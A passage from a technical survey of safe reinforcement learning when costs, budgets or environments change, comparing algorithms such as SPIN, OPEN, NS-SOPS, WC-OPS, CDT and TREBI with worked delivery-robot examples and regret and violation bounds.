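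Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose a candidate has an advantage of 2 over the baseline at the start of the log, and this advantage declines steadily. If it falls by 1 over the log, the candidate is still ahead at the end. If it falls by 3, the candidate ends 1 behind, but its average advantage is 0.5, so a test with enough data accepts the harmful update. If it falls by 6, the candidate's average is 1 below the baseline's, and the test rejects it.

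Slow change is therefore still worth accounting for. Fast change can also be harmful, because the baseline may deteriorate quickly while the algorithm keeps returning to it. The violation rate doesn't capture this harm, since it measures only whether a new policy is worse than the baseline.

### Jumps and recurring changes

SPIN's assumption excludes abrupt changes, such as damage to a robot or a completely new task. Past changes of this kind are easier to handle because the owner can look for them in the log. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a test for them on logged data, and an analyst could then fit the trend only to episodes after the last abrupt change. This leaves fewer episodes and wider intervals, and the test cannot detect future changes.

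Some abrupt changes recur, such as the one from Friday to Saturday. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity in an estimator called OPFV. To predict a policy's value next Saturday, OPFV reweights data from past Saturdays and uses a regression model to correct for effects that the day of the week does not explain. Finer time categories reduce the bias but leave less data in each. The paper's setting has only one decision per episode, and the method has no safety test.

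Policies trained with OPFV on one month of logs from a video app achieved an estimated watch ratio (viewing time divided by video length) of 1.67 in the next month, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 0.6, so this is weak evidence that OPFV performs better. In simulations where time categories carried little information, OPFV did about as well as methods that ignore drift.

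If a jump does not recur, a guarantee requires a limit on the jump's size. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the whole distribution of returns and assumes that the jump changes the probability of falling below any given return by at most $\epsilon$. It then widens the confidence band by $\epsilon$ on each side. If returns lie between 0 and 20 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the lower bound on the mean falls by at most 1. The band stays valid after the jump, but someone has to supply $\epsilon$ and cannot confirm it from the log.

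### Drift that the agent causes

SPIN also assumes that the agent's own actions don't cause the drift. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which reduces what it can earn later by either method. Suppose each day of running reduces later returns by 1%. After 23 days, running earns about 7.9, less than the 8 the robot would earn if it had always walked. But walking would now earn only 6.3, so a test that compares the two policies on that day correctly ranks running higher. Every update can therefore satisfy SPIN's guarantee while the robot ends up earning less than if it had kept the baseline.

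The proposed remedy, OPEN, assumes that the environment may change but the way it changes stays fixed. A policy's next performance must depend only on its current performance and on which policy runs in between. OPEN therefore predicts each episode's performance from the previous episode's rather than from the date. It uses importance weights first to estimate how the policy would have performed, and then to correct for how the logged actions changed the environment. Noise in the previous episode's estimate would make its predicted effect on the next episode too small, so OPEN first smooths that estimate using the one before it. With enough data, the method recovers the true relationship if it is linear.

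In four simulated problems, including a car whose motors wear down and the dispatch of air ambulances, OPEN generally predicted future performance better than Prognosticator's regression. It did so even in the diabetes simulator, where only outside causes produced the drift. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of extrapolating with sine and cosine waves, a weakness SPIN shares. OPEN only estimates performance, and a safe update rule would also need confidence intervals. The estimates were also sometimes very noisy when the changes were fast.

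### From forecast returns to forecast costs

SPIN's measure of safety is return, so a policy can pass its test and still exceed a cost budget. The test can be adapted by recording the cost of each episode separately and forecasting it in the same way. A candidate would then have to meet two conditions,

$$\underline J_{k+h}(\pi)>\overline J_{k+h}(\pi_b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline C_{k+h}(\pi)\le d_{k+h},$$

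where lines below and above mark lower and upper confidence bounds, $C$ is the expected cost, and $d_{k+h}$ is the budget that will apply in that episode. With three bounds in use, each could have a risk of $\delta/3$.

Parts of this test have precedents in environments that do not drift. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) puts a confidence bound directly on a new policy's safety performance before deployment. *SNPL* (2025) returns a policy only if every protected outcome stays above a chosen proportion of the baseline's value, using lower bounds that hold jointly.

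Some cost shifts would be easy to include in the test. If the owner announces a new budget, the test uses the new number. For a new cost function, an analyst can recompute the cost of every logged episode if the log contains the relevant details. A gradual change in hazards or dynamics needs a forecast, and the smooth-trend assumption must then hold for cost as well as return.

Rare harms are a more serious problem. If an accident happens in 1% of episodes, a log of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. Every estimated cost and residual is then zero. The wild bootstrap flips the signs of residuals, which changes nothing when they are all zero, so it gives an interval of zero width around zero cost. The 2015 bound of Thomas and colleagues is safer because one of its terms stays positive even when the sample has no variation. A cost version of SPIN would need a similar allowance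 for harms that the log doesn't contain.

Checking a limit on the violation rate requires a forecast of the cost distribution, not only its mean. The method in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* could provide this forecast by treating cost as the return. For each of several cost levels, it estimates the probability that the cost fell below that level in each past episode, fits a trend to those probabilities and extrapolates. In a drifting recommender system with 1,000 logged episodes, this method gave more accurate confidence bands than a version that ignored drift, although the bands widened with faster drift. The bands are approximate for finite logs, and the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with episode length.

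*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated tests to the cost of managing stock, which it minimises without setting a budget. A language model writes ordering rules for a shop whose demand changes over time, and the system replays each rule on recent demand. A new rule goes into use only if the test shows with high confidence that it costs less than a trusted one. Replay avoids importance sampling because the log already contains the demand that each rule would have faced. The system beat standard ordering rules in 83% of comparisons on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data. Its guarantee assumes that gains in replay carry over to the next period, which SPIN tries to justify with a forecast.

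*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead predicts the surrounding conditions and derives new constraints from them. Either kind of forecast requires the changes to follow some pattern. If an adversary chooses the costs, there may be no trend to fit, and the agent has to limit the damage as it learns.

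## Learning when costs change from episode to episode

An agent that gets no warning when costs change has to choose its next policy before it knows what that policy will cost, so it will sometimes exceed the budget. In online learning theory, the usual aim is for both total lost reward and total excess cost to grow *sublinearly*, meaning more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. A total that grows like $\sqrt T$ is about 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

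### Counting excess cost and lost reward

Let $J_t(\pi)$ and $c_t(\pi)$ be the expected return and cost of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy the agent runs. With a budget of $d$, there are two common totals for excess cost:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t(\pi_t)-d\big),\qquad V_T^{+}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;c_t(\pi_t)-d\big).$$

Low-cost episodes cancel high-cost ones in $V_T$, whereas the positive constraint violation, $V_T^{+}$, allows no cancellation. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, defend cancellation with examples from supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus on one day can cover a shortage on another. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, reject it because avoiding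 a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. The right choice depends on whether lower costs in later episodes can make up for earlier harm.

Regret is the reference policy's total return minus the agent's, and it depends heavily on the choice of reference when costs change. A *static* reference is one policy for all episodes, while a *dynamic* reference can be a different policy in each. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 3. Plan B still earns 4 at cost 1 and plan A still earns 10, but A's cost now alternates from one episode to the next. The table gives the average return of three references.

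| Reference | A costs 0 and 6 in turn | A costs 1 and 15 in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Static, within budget on average over all episodes | 10 | 5.71 |
| Static, within budget in every episode | 6.4 | 4.86 |
| Dynamic, within budget in every episode | 8.2 | 7.43 |

When A's cost alternates between 0 and 6, always choosing A costs 3 on average, so the first reference earns the full 10, even though it exceeds the budget by 3 in every second episode. The dynamic reference earns less because it must stay within budget in every episode. When the cost alternates between 1 and 15, the dynamic reference earns the most because it can use A freely whenever A costs 1. Low regret against one reference therefore doesn't imply low regret against another.

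### Why no learner can always achieve both

Suppose the robot has two routes and a cost budget of 1 per episode. The back route earns no reward and costs 1. The hall earns a reward of 1 and costs 2 for the first 5,000 of 10,000 episodes. There are two possible futures for the remaining 5,000 episodes: a quiet one, where the hall costs 0, and a busy one, where it still costs 2.

In the quiet future, always using the hall costs 1 on average, so this policy complies and earns 10,000. In the busy future, the only policy that complies on average is always using the back route. The two futures look identical for the first 5,000 episodes, so any learner uses the hall the same expected number of times, $x$, during those episodes in both. Its regret in the quiet future is at least $5{,}000-x$. Its violation in the busy future is at least $x$, even with cancellation, because no route costs less than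 1 and the learner can never make up the excess. This regret and violation add up to at least 5,000, or half of $T$. The same argument works for any $T$, so at least one of them must grow linearly in $T$.

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves the general result that if an adversary picks the costs, no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best static policy that complies on average. The two-route example is easy because the back route leaves no slack to make up for earlier excess. The paper's proof uses a game in which the learner can make up for it. The risky action always earns 1, and its cost is 1 over the limit in bad rounds and 1 under it in good rounds. The cautious action's cost is always 1 under the limit, but it earns 0 in good rounds and −1 in bad ones.

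The opponent makes every round bad until the learner's share of risky actions falls to 3/4, then gives an equal number of good rounds and starts again. A learner that never drops to 3/4 breaks the limit, which allows the risky action at most half the time when all rounds are bad. If the learner does drop to 3/4, half the rounds have been good by the end of each cycle, so always choosing the risky action would have met the limit and earned 1 per round. The learner has chosen it at most 7/8 of the time, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round. In this game, the best return anyone can guarantee while meeting the limit is $1-q$ per round, where $q$ is the share of bad rounds. When half the rounds are bad, that is 0.5, while the reference earns 1.

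Researchers have avoided this result in several ways. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) weakens the reference by requiring it to meet the budget over every window of $K$ rounds, where $K$ grows more slowly than $T$. In the two-route example, this rules out always using the hall, because the hall is over budget throughout the first half. Other researchers limit how much the costs may change, or compare the learner's return with only a fraction of the best return.

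### Two measures of change

*Corruption* compares every episode with one fixed cost function, chosen to make the total as small as possible. A *variation budget* adds up the changes from each episode to the next. (It is a limit on change and has nothing to do with the cost budget.) If $g_t(s,a)$ is the mean cost of action $a$ in state $s$ during episode $t$, the two measures are

$$C=\min_{g}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\big|g_t(s,a)-g(s,a)\big|,\qquad B=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|g_{t+1}(s,a)-g_t(s,a)\big| .$$

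For a change in the cost of a single action over 10,000 episodes, they give very different numbers.

| Change in the cost | Corruption $C$ | Variation $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent jump of 0.2 halfway | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Steady rise of 0.2 over the whole period | 500 | 0.2 |
| Rise of 0.2 in 100 isolated episodes | 20 | 40 |
| Alternation between two values 0.2 apart | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Corruption is a suitable measure when the environment is basically fixed and only occasionally disturbed, while a variation budget suits one that changes and then stays changed, as when the robot's hall becomes a hospital ward. Corruption also adds up the changes in all state–action pairs, so a jump that affects ten of them counts ten times. The variation budget counts only the largest change at each step of the episode.

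### Wider confidence bounds

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues proposed NS-SOPS (non-stationary safe optimistic policy search) for environments with limited corruption. Rewards and costs may both change, and $C$ is the larger of their two corruption totals. The transition probabilities are unknown but must stay the same, so the method can handle a rise in the cost of each near-collision but not a wet floor that makes near-collisions more frequent. The agent receives *bandit feedback*, meaning it sees rewards and costs only for the actions it takes.

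The algorithm keeps the average observed reward and cost of every state–action pair. After $N$ visits to a pair, with $m$ constraints and a permitted risk of error $\delta$, it puts a margin around the average cost of

$$\xi=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mTSA/\delta)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{T}\right\},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The square root is the usual allowance for random noise. The term $C/N$ covers the possibility that most of the corruption happened during those particular visits. The term $C/T$ covers the gap between the fixed cost function in the definition of corruption and the true average over all episodes.

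NS-SOPS then adds a margin of this kind to each reward and subtracts $\xi$ from each cost. Using these optimistic values, it solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost is within budget. Lowering the costs keeps the reference policy among the candidates, but it also lets the agent run policies that turn out to be over budget. OptPess-LP, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues that starts from a known safe policy, instead adds its margin to the cost.

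With 10,000 episodes, 100 state–action pairs, one constraint and $\delta=0.05$, the margin after 5,000 visits is 0.04 if nothing changes. The permanent jump of 0.2 raises $C$ to 1,000 and the margin to 0.34, when the cost of a step can only be between 0 and 1. For any pair with 1,000 visits or fewer, the margin is then at its maximum of 1, so the algorithm treats the pair's cost as zero. A single shift can therefore make NS-SOPS very permissive about actions it has not tried often.

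With high probability, its regret against the best static policy that complies on average and its positive constraint violation are both of order $\sqrt T+C$. This is consistent with the impossibility result because $C$ can grow in proportion to $T$, as it does in the two-route example. The full bound multiplies $C$ by $SA\ln T$. Ignoring constants, the jump adds about 920,000 to the bound, although an agent that takes 20 steps per episode can incur a total cost of at most 200,000. The bound shows how performance degrades as corruption grows, but it is too loose at this scale to serve as a safety limit.

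The algorithm also requires $C$ as an input. If the user's estimate is too low, the violation bound still holds, but the search may exclude the best compliant policy, which increases regret. If it is too high, the algorithm is more permissive than necessary, and the violation bound grows with the estimate. A low estimate therefore better suits a user who cares mainly about safety.

For an unknown $C$, Lag-FTRL runs several copies of NS-SOPS, one for each guess of $C$ (2, 4, 8 and so on), which makes 14 copies for 10,000 episodes. In each episode it picks one copy at random, runs that copy's policy and gives the resulting data only to that copy. It then adjusts the probability of picking each copy based on the reward that copy lost plus a penalty for how far it is estimated to have gone over budget. Without the penalty, Lag-FTRL could favor copies with high guesses because they earn more reward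 by going over budget. The penalty weight is $(Lm+1)/\rho$, where $L$ is the number of steps, $m$ is the number of constraints and $\rho$ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under the budget on average. The user has to supply $\rho$ or a lower bound on it. With $L=20$ and one constraint, a margin of 2 gives a weight of 10.5 and a margin of 0.1 gives 210.

The combined procedure still achieves rates of order $\sqrt T+C$, with extra factors for the number of constraints and the logarithm of $T$. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues report the same rates in *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, the conference version of this work.

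### Forgetting old data

NS-SOPS never discards an observation, which is a weakness after a permanent change. Ding and Lavaei instead divide the run into blocks and restart the agent's value estimates at the beginning of each. Within each block, the agent improves its policy through Lagrangian updates. The rewards, costs and transition probabilities may change between episodes, as long as the total change stays within a known variation budget. The cost budget may change too if the agent knows the new value.

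Their method also requires the agent to know either how much the costs and transitions vary within each block or a margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every episode. With a known margin and a countable set of states, dynamic regret and violation both grow like $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. With known local variation, the user can make violation grow more slowly by accepting faster growth in regret, moving from $T^{2/3}$ for regret and $T^{5/6}$ for violation to $T^{3/4}$ for both. In all of these bounds, $B$ includes a term for changes in the best policy, because a small change in cost can make a completely different policy optimal.

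Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, also use restarts, but their agent learns action values without estimating transition probabilities. With a variation budget of 1 and 10,000 episodes, it restarts every 251 episodes. If the variation budget is unknown, a second learning algorithm chooses the restart interval by trial and error.

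Their violation bound is zero, lower than the others, but it lets savings in later episodes cancel earlier excess and holds only when $T$ is large enough. The algorithm creates these savings by aiming for a budget slightly tighter than the real one, and in short runs the tightening would exceed the available slack. With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 2, their theorem requires about $10^{61}$ episodes.

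| | NS-SOPS | Ding and Lavaei | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Static, complies on average | Dynamic, complies in every episode | Dynamic, complies in every episode |
| Cancellation between episodes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transitions may change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regret | $\sqrt T+C$ | $T^{2/3}B^{1/3}$ to $T^{3/4}B^{1/3}$ | $T^{4/5}B^{1/3}$, or $T^{8/9}B^{1/3}$ if $B$ is unknown |
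| Regret rate for one jump of 0.2 | 1,100 | 271 | 927 |
| Regret rate for 100 isolated rises of 0.2 | 120 | 1,587 | 5,420 |

The last two rows evaluate the fastest rate in each column at $T=10{,}000$ using the earlier values of $C$ and $B$, leaving out all other factors and Ding and Lavaei's term for changes in the best policy. The comparison is rough, and the references differ. Still, it shows that a method with a better exponent on $T$ is not better in every case. Restarting helps when changes last, but otherwise it discards useful data.

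### Preparing for fixed or arbitrary costs

Corruption and variation bounds become useless when costs change all the time. *Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms still have guarantees in that case. The guarantees are ordinary if the costs come from a fixed distribution and weaker if an adversary picks them, and the algorithms don't require knowing which is true. Stradi, Germano and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for CMDPs in *Online Learning in CMDPs*, assuming *full feedback*, in which the agent sees the rewards and costs of all actions after each episode. Later work extended the approach to bandit feedback. When costs were fixed, its rate was either $\sqrt T/\rho^2$, which is poor if $\rho$ is small, or $T^{3/4}$.

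A positive $\rho$ means that at least one policy stays strictly under the budget, an assumption known as *Slater's condition*. This limits how large a Lagrange multiplier needs to be, which is mathematically convenient, but the condition fails if the safest available policy uses the whole budget. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumption for fixed cost distributions with WC-OPS, an algorithm that has no multiplier. In each episode, WC-OPS estimates which policies stay within the budget and takes one step towards higher reward within that set.

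WC-OPS estimates each cost with a weighted average. It weights all observations equally while the agent's total observed overshoot stays below a threshold that grows like $\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of episodes so far. Fixed costs should rarely push the total past this threshold. If the total exceeds it, the algorithm gives recent observations more weight, and the estimated set of compliant policies starts to follow the changes in costs.

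For 20 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.05$, however, the published constants put the threshold above the largest possible overshoot for roughly the first 80 million episodes. In any shorter run, the algorithm would take plain averages however the costs changed. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound is even larger, but a practical version would need a much lower threshold.

When an adversary picks the costs, WC-OPS guarantees sublinear regret only against a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best unconstrained return, where $\rho \le 1$ is the smallest margin by which the safest policy complies at any step of any episode. This fraction is a third when $\rho$ is 0.5 and about 9% when $\rho$ is 0.1. When $\rho$ is 0, the regret guarantee is vacuous, but the bound on violation with cancellation still holds.

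This guarantee doesn't improve when the adversary changes the costs only slightly. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to a measure of corruption, but one that counts only changes in cost. NS-SOPS counts changes in reward as well, so its bounds become useless if rewards change constantly, even when costs are fixed. The paper's results are for bandit problems, which have several actions but no changing state. With full feedback, regret and positive violation are of order $\sqrt T+C$, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. With bandit feedback on costs, regret rises to $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$, because the agent may have too little data on the actions that the best policy uses. The algorithm therefore starts with about $\sqrt T$ rounds of uniformly random choices, which is a drawback if some actions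 are dangerous.

### A reference that always complies

In *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025) let costs change arbitrarily and still obtain regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt T$. They avoid the impossibility result by measuring regret against a static policy that complies in every episode. In the two-route example, this reference policy takes the back route and earns zero. When A's cost alternates between 0 and 6, the reference policy earns 6.4, compared with 10 for a policy that complies only on average. If no policy complies in every episode, the guarantee has no reference policy.

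The OMDPD algorithm keeps a running total of positive overshoot and raises its penalty on further overshoot exponentially with that total. The penalty never falls, but, like FCPO's, it applies only to costs above the budget. The main theorem assumes that rewards come from a fixed distribution. The agent sees rewards only for its own actions, but after each episode it learns what every possible action would have cost. Such complete cost information is realistic if somebody publishes a new table of charges, but much less so if the agent has to discover where collisions are likely.

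To simulate adversarial costs, Zhu and colleagues drew new costs independently from seven fixed values in each episode, and positive violation grew sublinearly over 3,000 episodes. This tests the algorithm against random noise, but a cost that stays low for a long time and then jumps would have better tested how it handles lasting shifts. *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* addresses arbitrary rewards and costs together under bandit feedback. It converts the task into a simpler optimisation problem that needs only one geometric projection per round.

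### Strict limits with fixed costs

The word "adversarial" in a paper's title often refers only to rewards, as in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. That paper also notes that researchers use "hard" in three ways. It can mean that total positive violation grows sublinearly, that it stays below a constant however long the run lasts, or that every episode's policy satisfies the constraints.

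In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) study the last and strictest of these. Rewards may change arbitrarily, costs come from a fixed distribution, and the agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost is under the budget by a margin $\kappa$. As with OptPess-LP, a small $\kappa$ leaves little room to explore.

The MA-OPS algorithm first uses the known policy's small safety margin $\kappa$ to look for a safer policy. It finds one with at least half of the largest possible margin $\rho$ within order $1/(\kappa\rho)$ episodes, without exceeding the budget, and then explores from there. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(\kappa\rho)$, and no algorithm that always complies can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Suppose the robot has a budget of 3 and knows only a plan that costs 2.9, while an undiscovered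 plan B costs 1. After 10,000 episodes, ignoring other factors, the regret rate falls from 1,000 to 55.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of each step. An action counts as safe only if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to still has a safe action. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, removes actions from its candidate set as evidence against them accumulates, and it doesn't need a safe policy to start from. Mean rewards and costs may differ between steps but must stay the same from one episode to the next.

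For environments with too many states to count, researchers assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear in a set of known features. Recent advances here also concern changing rewards. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) treats the constraint as fixed and known. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, allow unknown costs drawn from a fixed distribution and prove a $T^{3/4}$ rate for regret and constraint violation, with full feedback on rewards and bandit feedback on costs. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) improves the rate to $\sqrt T$ for arbitrary rewards and fixed cost distributions, and remains computationally practical in large state spaces.

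The table compares the main algorithms for countable states. Violation means positive violation unless the entry mentions cancellation.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Costs | Feedback | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-SOPS | Change within $C$ | Change within $C$ | Bandit | $\sqrt T+C$ | $\sqrt T+C$ |
| WC-OPS, fixed costs | Arbitrary | Fixed distribution | Bandit | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
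| WC-OPS, changing costs | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | Bandit | $\sqrt T$, against a fraction of the best return | $\sqrt T$, with cancellation |
| OMDPD | Fixed distribution | Arbitrary, if one policy always complies | Bandit on rewards, full on costs | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| MA-OPS | Arbitrary | Fixed distribution | Bandit | $\sqrt T/\rho+1/(\kappa\rho)$ | None |
| SVAE | Fixed means | Fixed means | Bandit | At most $\sqrt T$ | At most $\sqrt T$, summed over steps |

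MA-OPS is the only one that keeps every episode's policy within the budget, and it requires the cost distribution to stay fixed.

### The episodes just after a change

None of the bounds for changing costs guarantees that the first episode after a change stays within budget. A total violation of 100 over 10,000 episodes could consist of 50 consecutive episodes that are each 2 over budget. Those episodes would most likely come just after a sudden change in costs, when the agent's information is out of date.

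Suppose the robot has used plan A with probability 2/7 for 5,000 episodes, and A's cost then jumps from 8 to 15. The expected cost per episode rises at once from 3 to 5. If the robot estimates A's cost by averaging everything it has observed and picks the best mixture for that estimate, then after another 5,000 episodes the estimate is about 11.1 and the expected cost is still 3.8. The total overshoot since the jump is about 5,800. Optimistic margins like those of NS-SOPS would make the robot even slower to reduce its use of plan A.

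Even perfect learning would not solve this if the robot is compared with the wrong policy. Over all 10,000 episodes, A costs 11.5 on average, so the best static policy that complies on average uses A with probability 0.19. That policy costs 2.33 before the jump and 3.67 after it. A robot that followed it would have zero regret but be over budget in every episode of the second half.

Restarts shorten the algorithm's memory but also add risks. When Wei and colleagues' algorithm restarts, it resets every estimate to its most favourable value, so the agent has to relearn which actions are costly, even if nothing has changed. The resulting overshoots are hidden if later episodes have low enough costs to cancel them out.

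The totals are also computed from expected costs. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues explain that positive violation computed from realised costs would grow linearly even for the optimal policy, because chance alone puts some rounds over the limit. For the robot's original 2/7 mixture, the realised overshoots would total about 14,300 over 10,000 episodes.

To be sure of staying within the budget in the episode when costs change, an agent needs a policy that would comply under both the old costs and the new ones. It therefore needs to know in advance which changes are possible, or to receive a warning before it acts. A change in the budget itself often comes with such a warning.

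## Policies that accept a new cost budget after training

When only the budget changes, everything the agent has learned about rewards and hazards is still true, but it lacks the right policy because most constrained training methods fix the budget first and produce one policy for it. Retraining takes time and does not help if the budget changes during an episode.

One simple remedy is to train policies for a few budgets and choose between them at random. However, this meets the budgets in between only on average, as with the delivery robot's mixture of plans A and B. Researchers have therefore tried giving the budget to a single policy as an input, replanning for each budget, and switching between policies at every step.

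### The budget as an input

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds on the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns to imitate logged behaviour. Before each action, the model receives as input the recent states and actions and the reward still to come in that episode. It learns which actions tend to go with high returns, so a user can later specify a high return and get those actions.

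The constrained version, CDT, also reads the cost-to-go, which is the cost still to come. At deployment it works as follows.

1. The user enters a target return and a budget, for example 80 and 10.
2. The model reads both numbers and the current state, and draws an action from a probability distribution.
3. The program subtracts the reward and cost of that step from the two numbers. After a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, they become 78 and 9.
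4. The model reads the new numbers and chooses the next action.

*CORMA* (2026) carries this approach over to tasks with several constraints.

In training, the second number is the cost incurred over the rest of the logged episode, but in deployment it is the remaining budget. The model has therefore learned what to do in episodes that cost 10, which is not quite the same as what to do when the cost may be at most 10. If the robot exceeds the budget, the number also becomes negative, which never happens in training, so the robot's behaviour from then on is hard to predict.

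### Requests that cannot be met

The user can also request a return that is impossible to achieve within the budget. Suppose the robot's log contains plan A (return 10, cost 8), plan B (return 4, cost 1) and plan C, which uses a side corridor (return 7, cost 4). A user asks for a return of 10 on a budget of 4. No logged episode achieved both, so the model has no example to imitate. It may choose C and fall short of the requested return, or choose A and exceed the budget, because nothing in its training gives the budget priority.

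CDT handles this by adding artificial examples to the log. For a random infeasible pair of return and budget, it finds the logged episode with the highest return within that budget, here an episode of plan C. It keeps the states and actions but adds 3 to every return number, so that the episode appears to start with a request for 10. If the budget were 5, it would also add 1 to every cost number. The model learns to follow the best compliant behaviour when the requested return is too high, and to leave part of the budget unused if necessary.

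In tests on five simulated robot tasks with a budget of 10, CDT's mean cost was 0.72 times the budget. Without the artificial examples it was 1.54 times the budget, and a Decision Transformer with only a cost input added reached 4.42 times the budget. When the experimenters raised the target return and kept the budget fixed, CDT's cost stayed within the budget, but the cost of the version without artificial examples rose until it exceeded the budget. CDT also adjusted to changes in the budget without retraining, and its cost levelled off once the budget exceeded the highest cost of any logged episode.

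This remedy can fail when a logged episode has a low cost only by luck. If the hall happened to be empty during one round of plan A, the log contains an episode with a return of 10 and a cost of 0. CDT could then use that episode as the best example for every budget, and the robot would learn to enter the hall even when the budget is tiny. Liu and colleagues filter out such outliers and choose examples from episodes near the best one, but their analysis assumes that a policy can reliably reproduce any logged episode.

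### Learning from a few budgets

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the online case, where an agent can gather experience at only a few budgets. Their method, CCPO, first estimates the future reward and cost of each action for any budget $d$. It assumes that these values split into two parts,

$$Q(s,a\mid d)=\psi(s,a)^{\top}z(d),$$

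where $\psi$ describes the situation and action, and $z$ depends only on the budget. If $z$ changes smoothly with $d$, experience at budgets of 20 and 40 helps to estimate the values at 30.

CCPO then alternates between two steps. For each of many budgets, it calculates an improved action distribution

$$q(a\mid s,d)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s,d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a\mid d)-\lambda_d\,Q_c(s,a\mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

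$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost estimates, $\lambda_d$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that budget, and $\eta_d$ limits the change from the current policy. Solving a small convex optimisation problem gives both $\lambda_d$ and $\eta_d$, which avoids slowly adjusting a multiplier by trial and error. The second step trains a single policy to imitate all these distributions, with the budget as an input.

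The theory bounds the excess cost at untrained budgets, and the bound shrinks as the number of training budgets grows. It assumes that the values split as above, that $z$ is close to a polynomial in the budget, and that the training budgets divide the range evenly. The bound's numerical value depends on how badly the polynomial fits, which nobody knows in advance.

Yao and colleagues trained at budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested at every multiple of 5 from 10 to 70. At the budgets not used in training, CCPO's mean excess cost was between 0.3 and 3.3 on the five tasks, compared with 6 to 15 for a standard multiplier method with the budget as an extra input. They also tried blending the outputs of the two policies with the nearest budgets. One such blend had almost no excess cost on a running ant but an excess of 60 on a running drone. Blending differs from choosing one policy at random at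 the start of an episode, because if one policy steers left round a pillar and the other steers right, their average may hit it.

### Planning for a budget at run time

A planner can leave the budget out of training altogether. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, ask which distribution of whole episodes would earn the most while staying close to the log and within the budget. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of episode $\tau$ in the log, with return $R(\tau)$ and cost $C(\tau)$, the answer is

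$$q_d(\tau)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}p(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau)\le d,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly high returns count. If the robot's log contains plans A, B and C equally often and $\alpha=1$, a budget of 5 rules out A and gives C a probability of 95%. A budget of 3 leaves only B. The formula requires the log to contain enough episodes within the budget, and the exact minimum depends on how far from the log the method allows the policy to move.

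The algorithm, TREBI, approximates this distribution with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. At each decision, TREBI does the following:

1. It starts from a random plan and corrects it step by step towards the kind of episode found in the log.
2. At every correction it checks the plan's predicted cost. If this is within the remaining budget, it nudges the plan towards higher reward. Otherwise it nudges the plan towards higher reward and, more strongly, lower cost.
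3. The robot executes the first action of the finished plan.
4. The program subtracts the actual cost from the budget, allows for discounting, and plans again.

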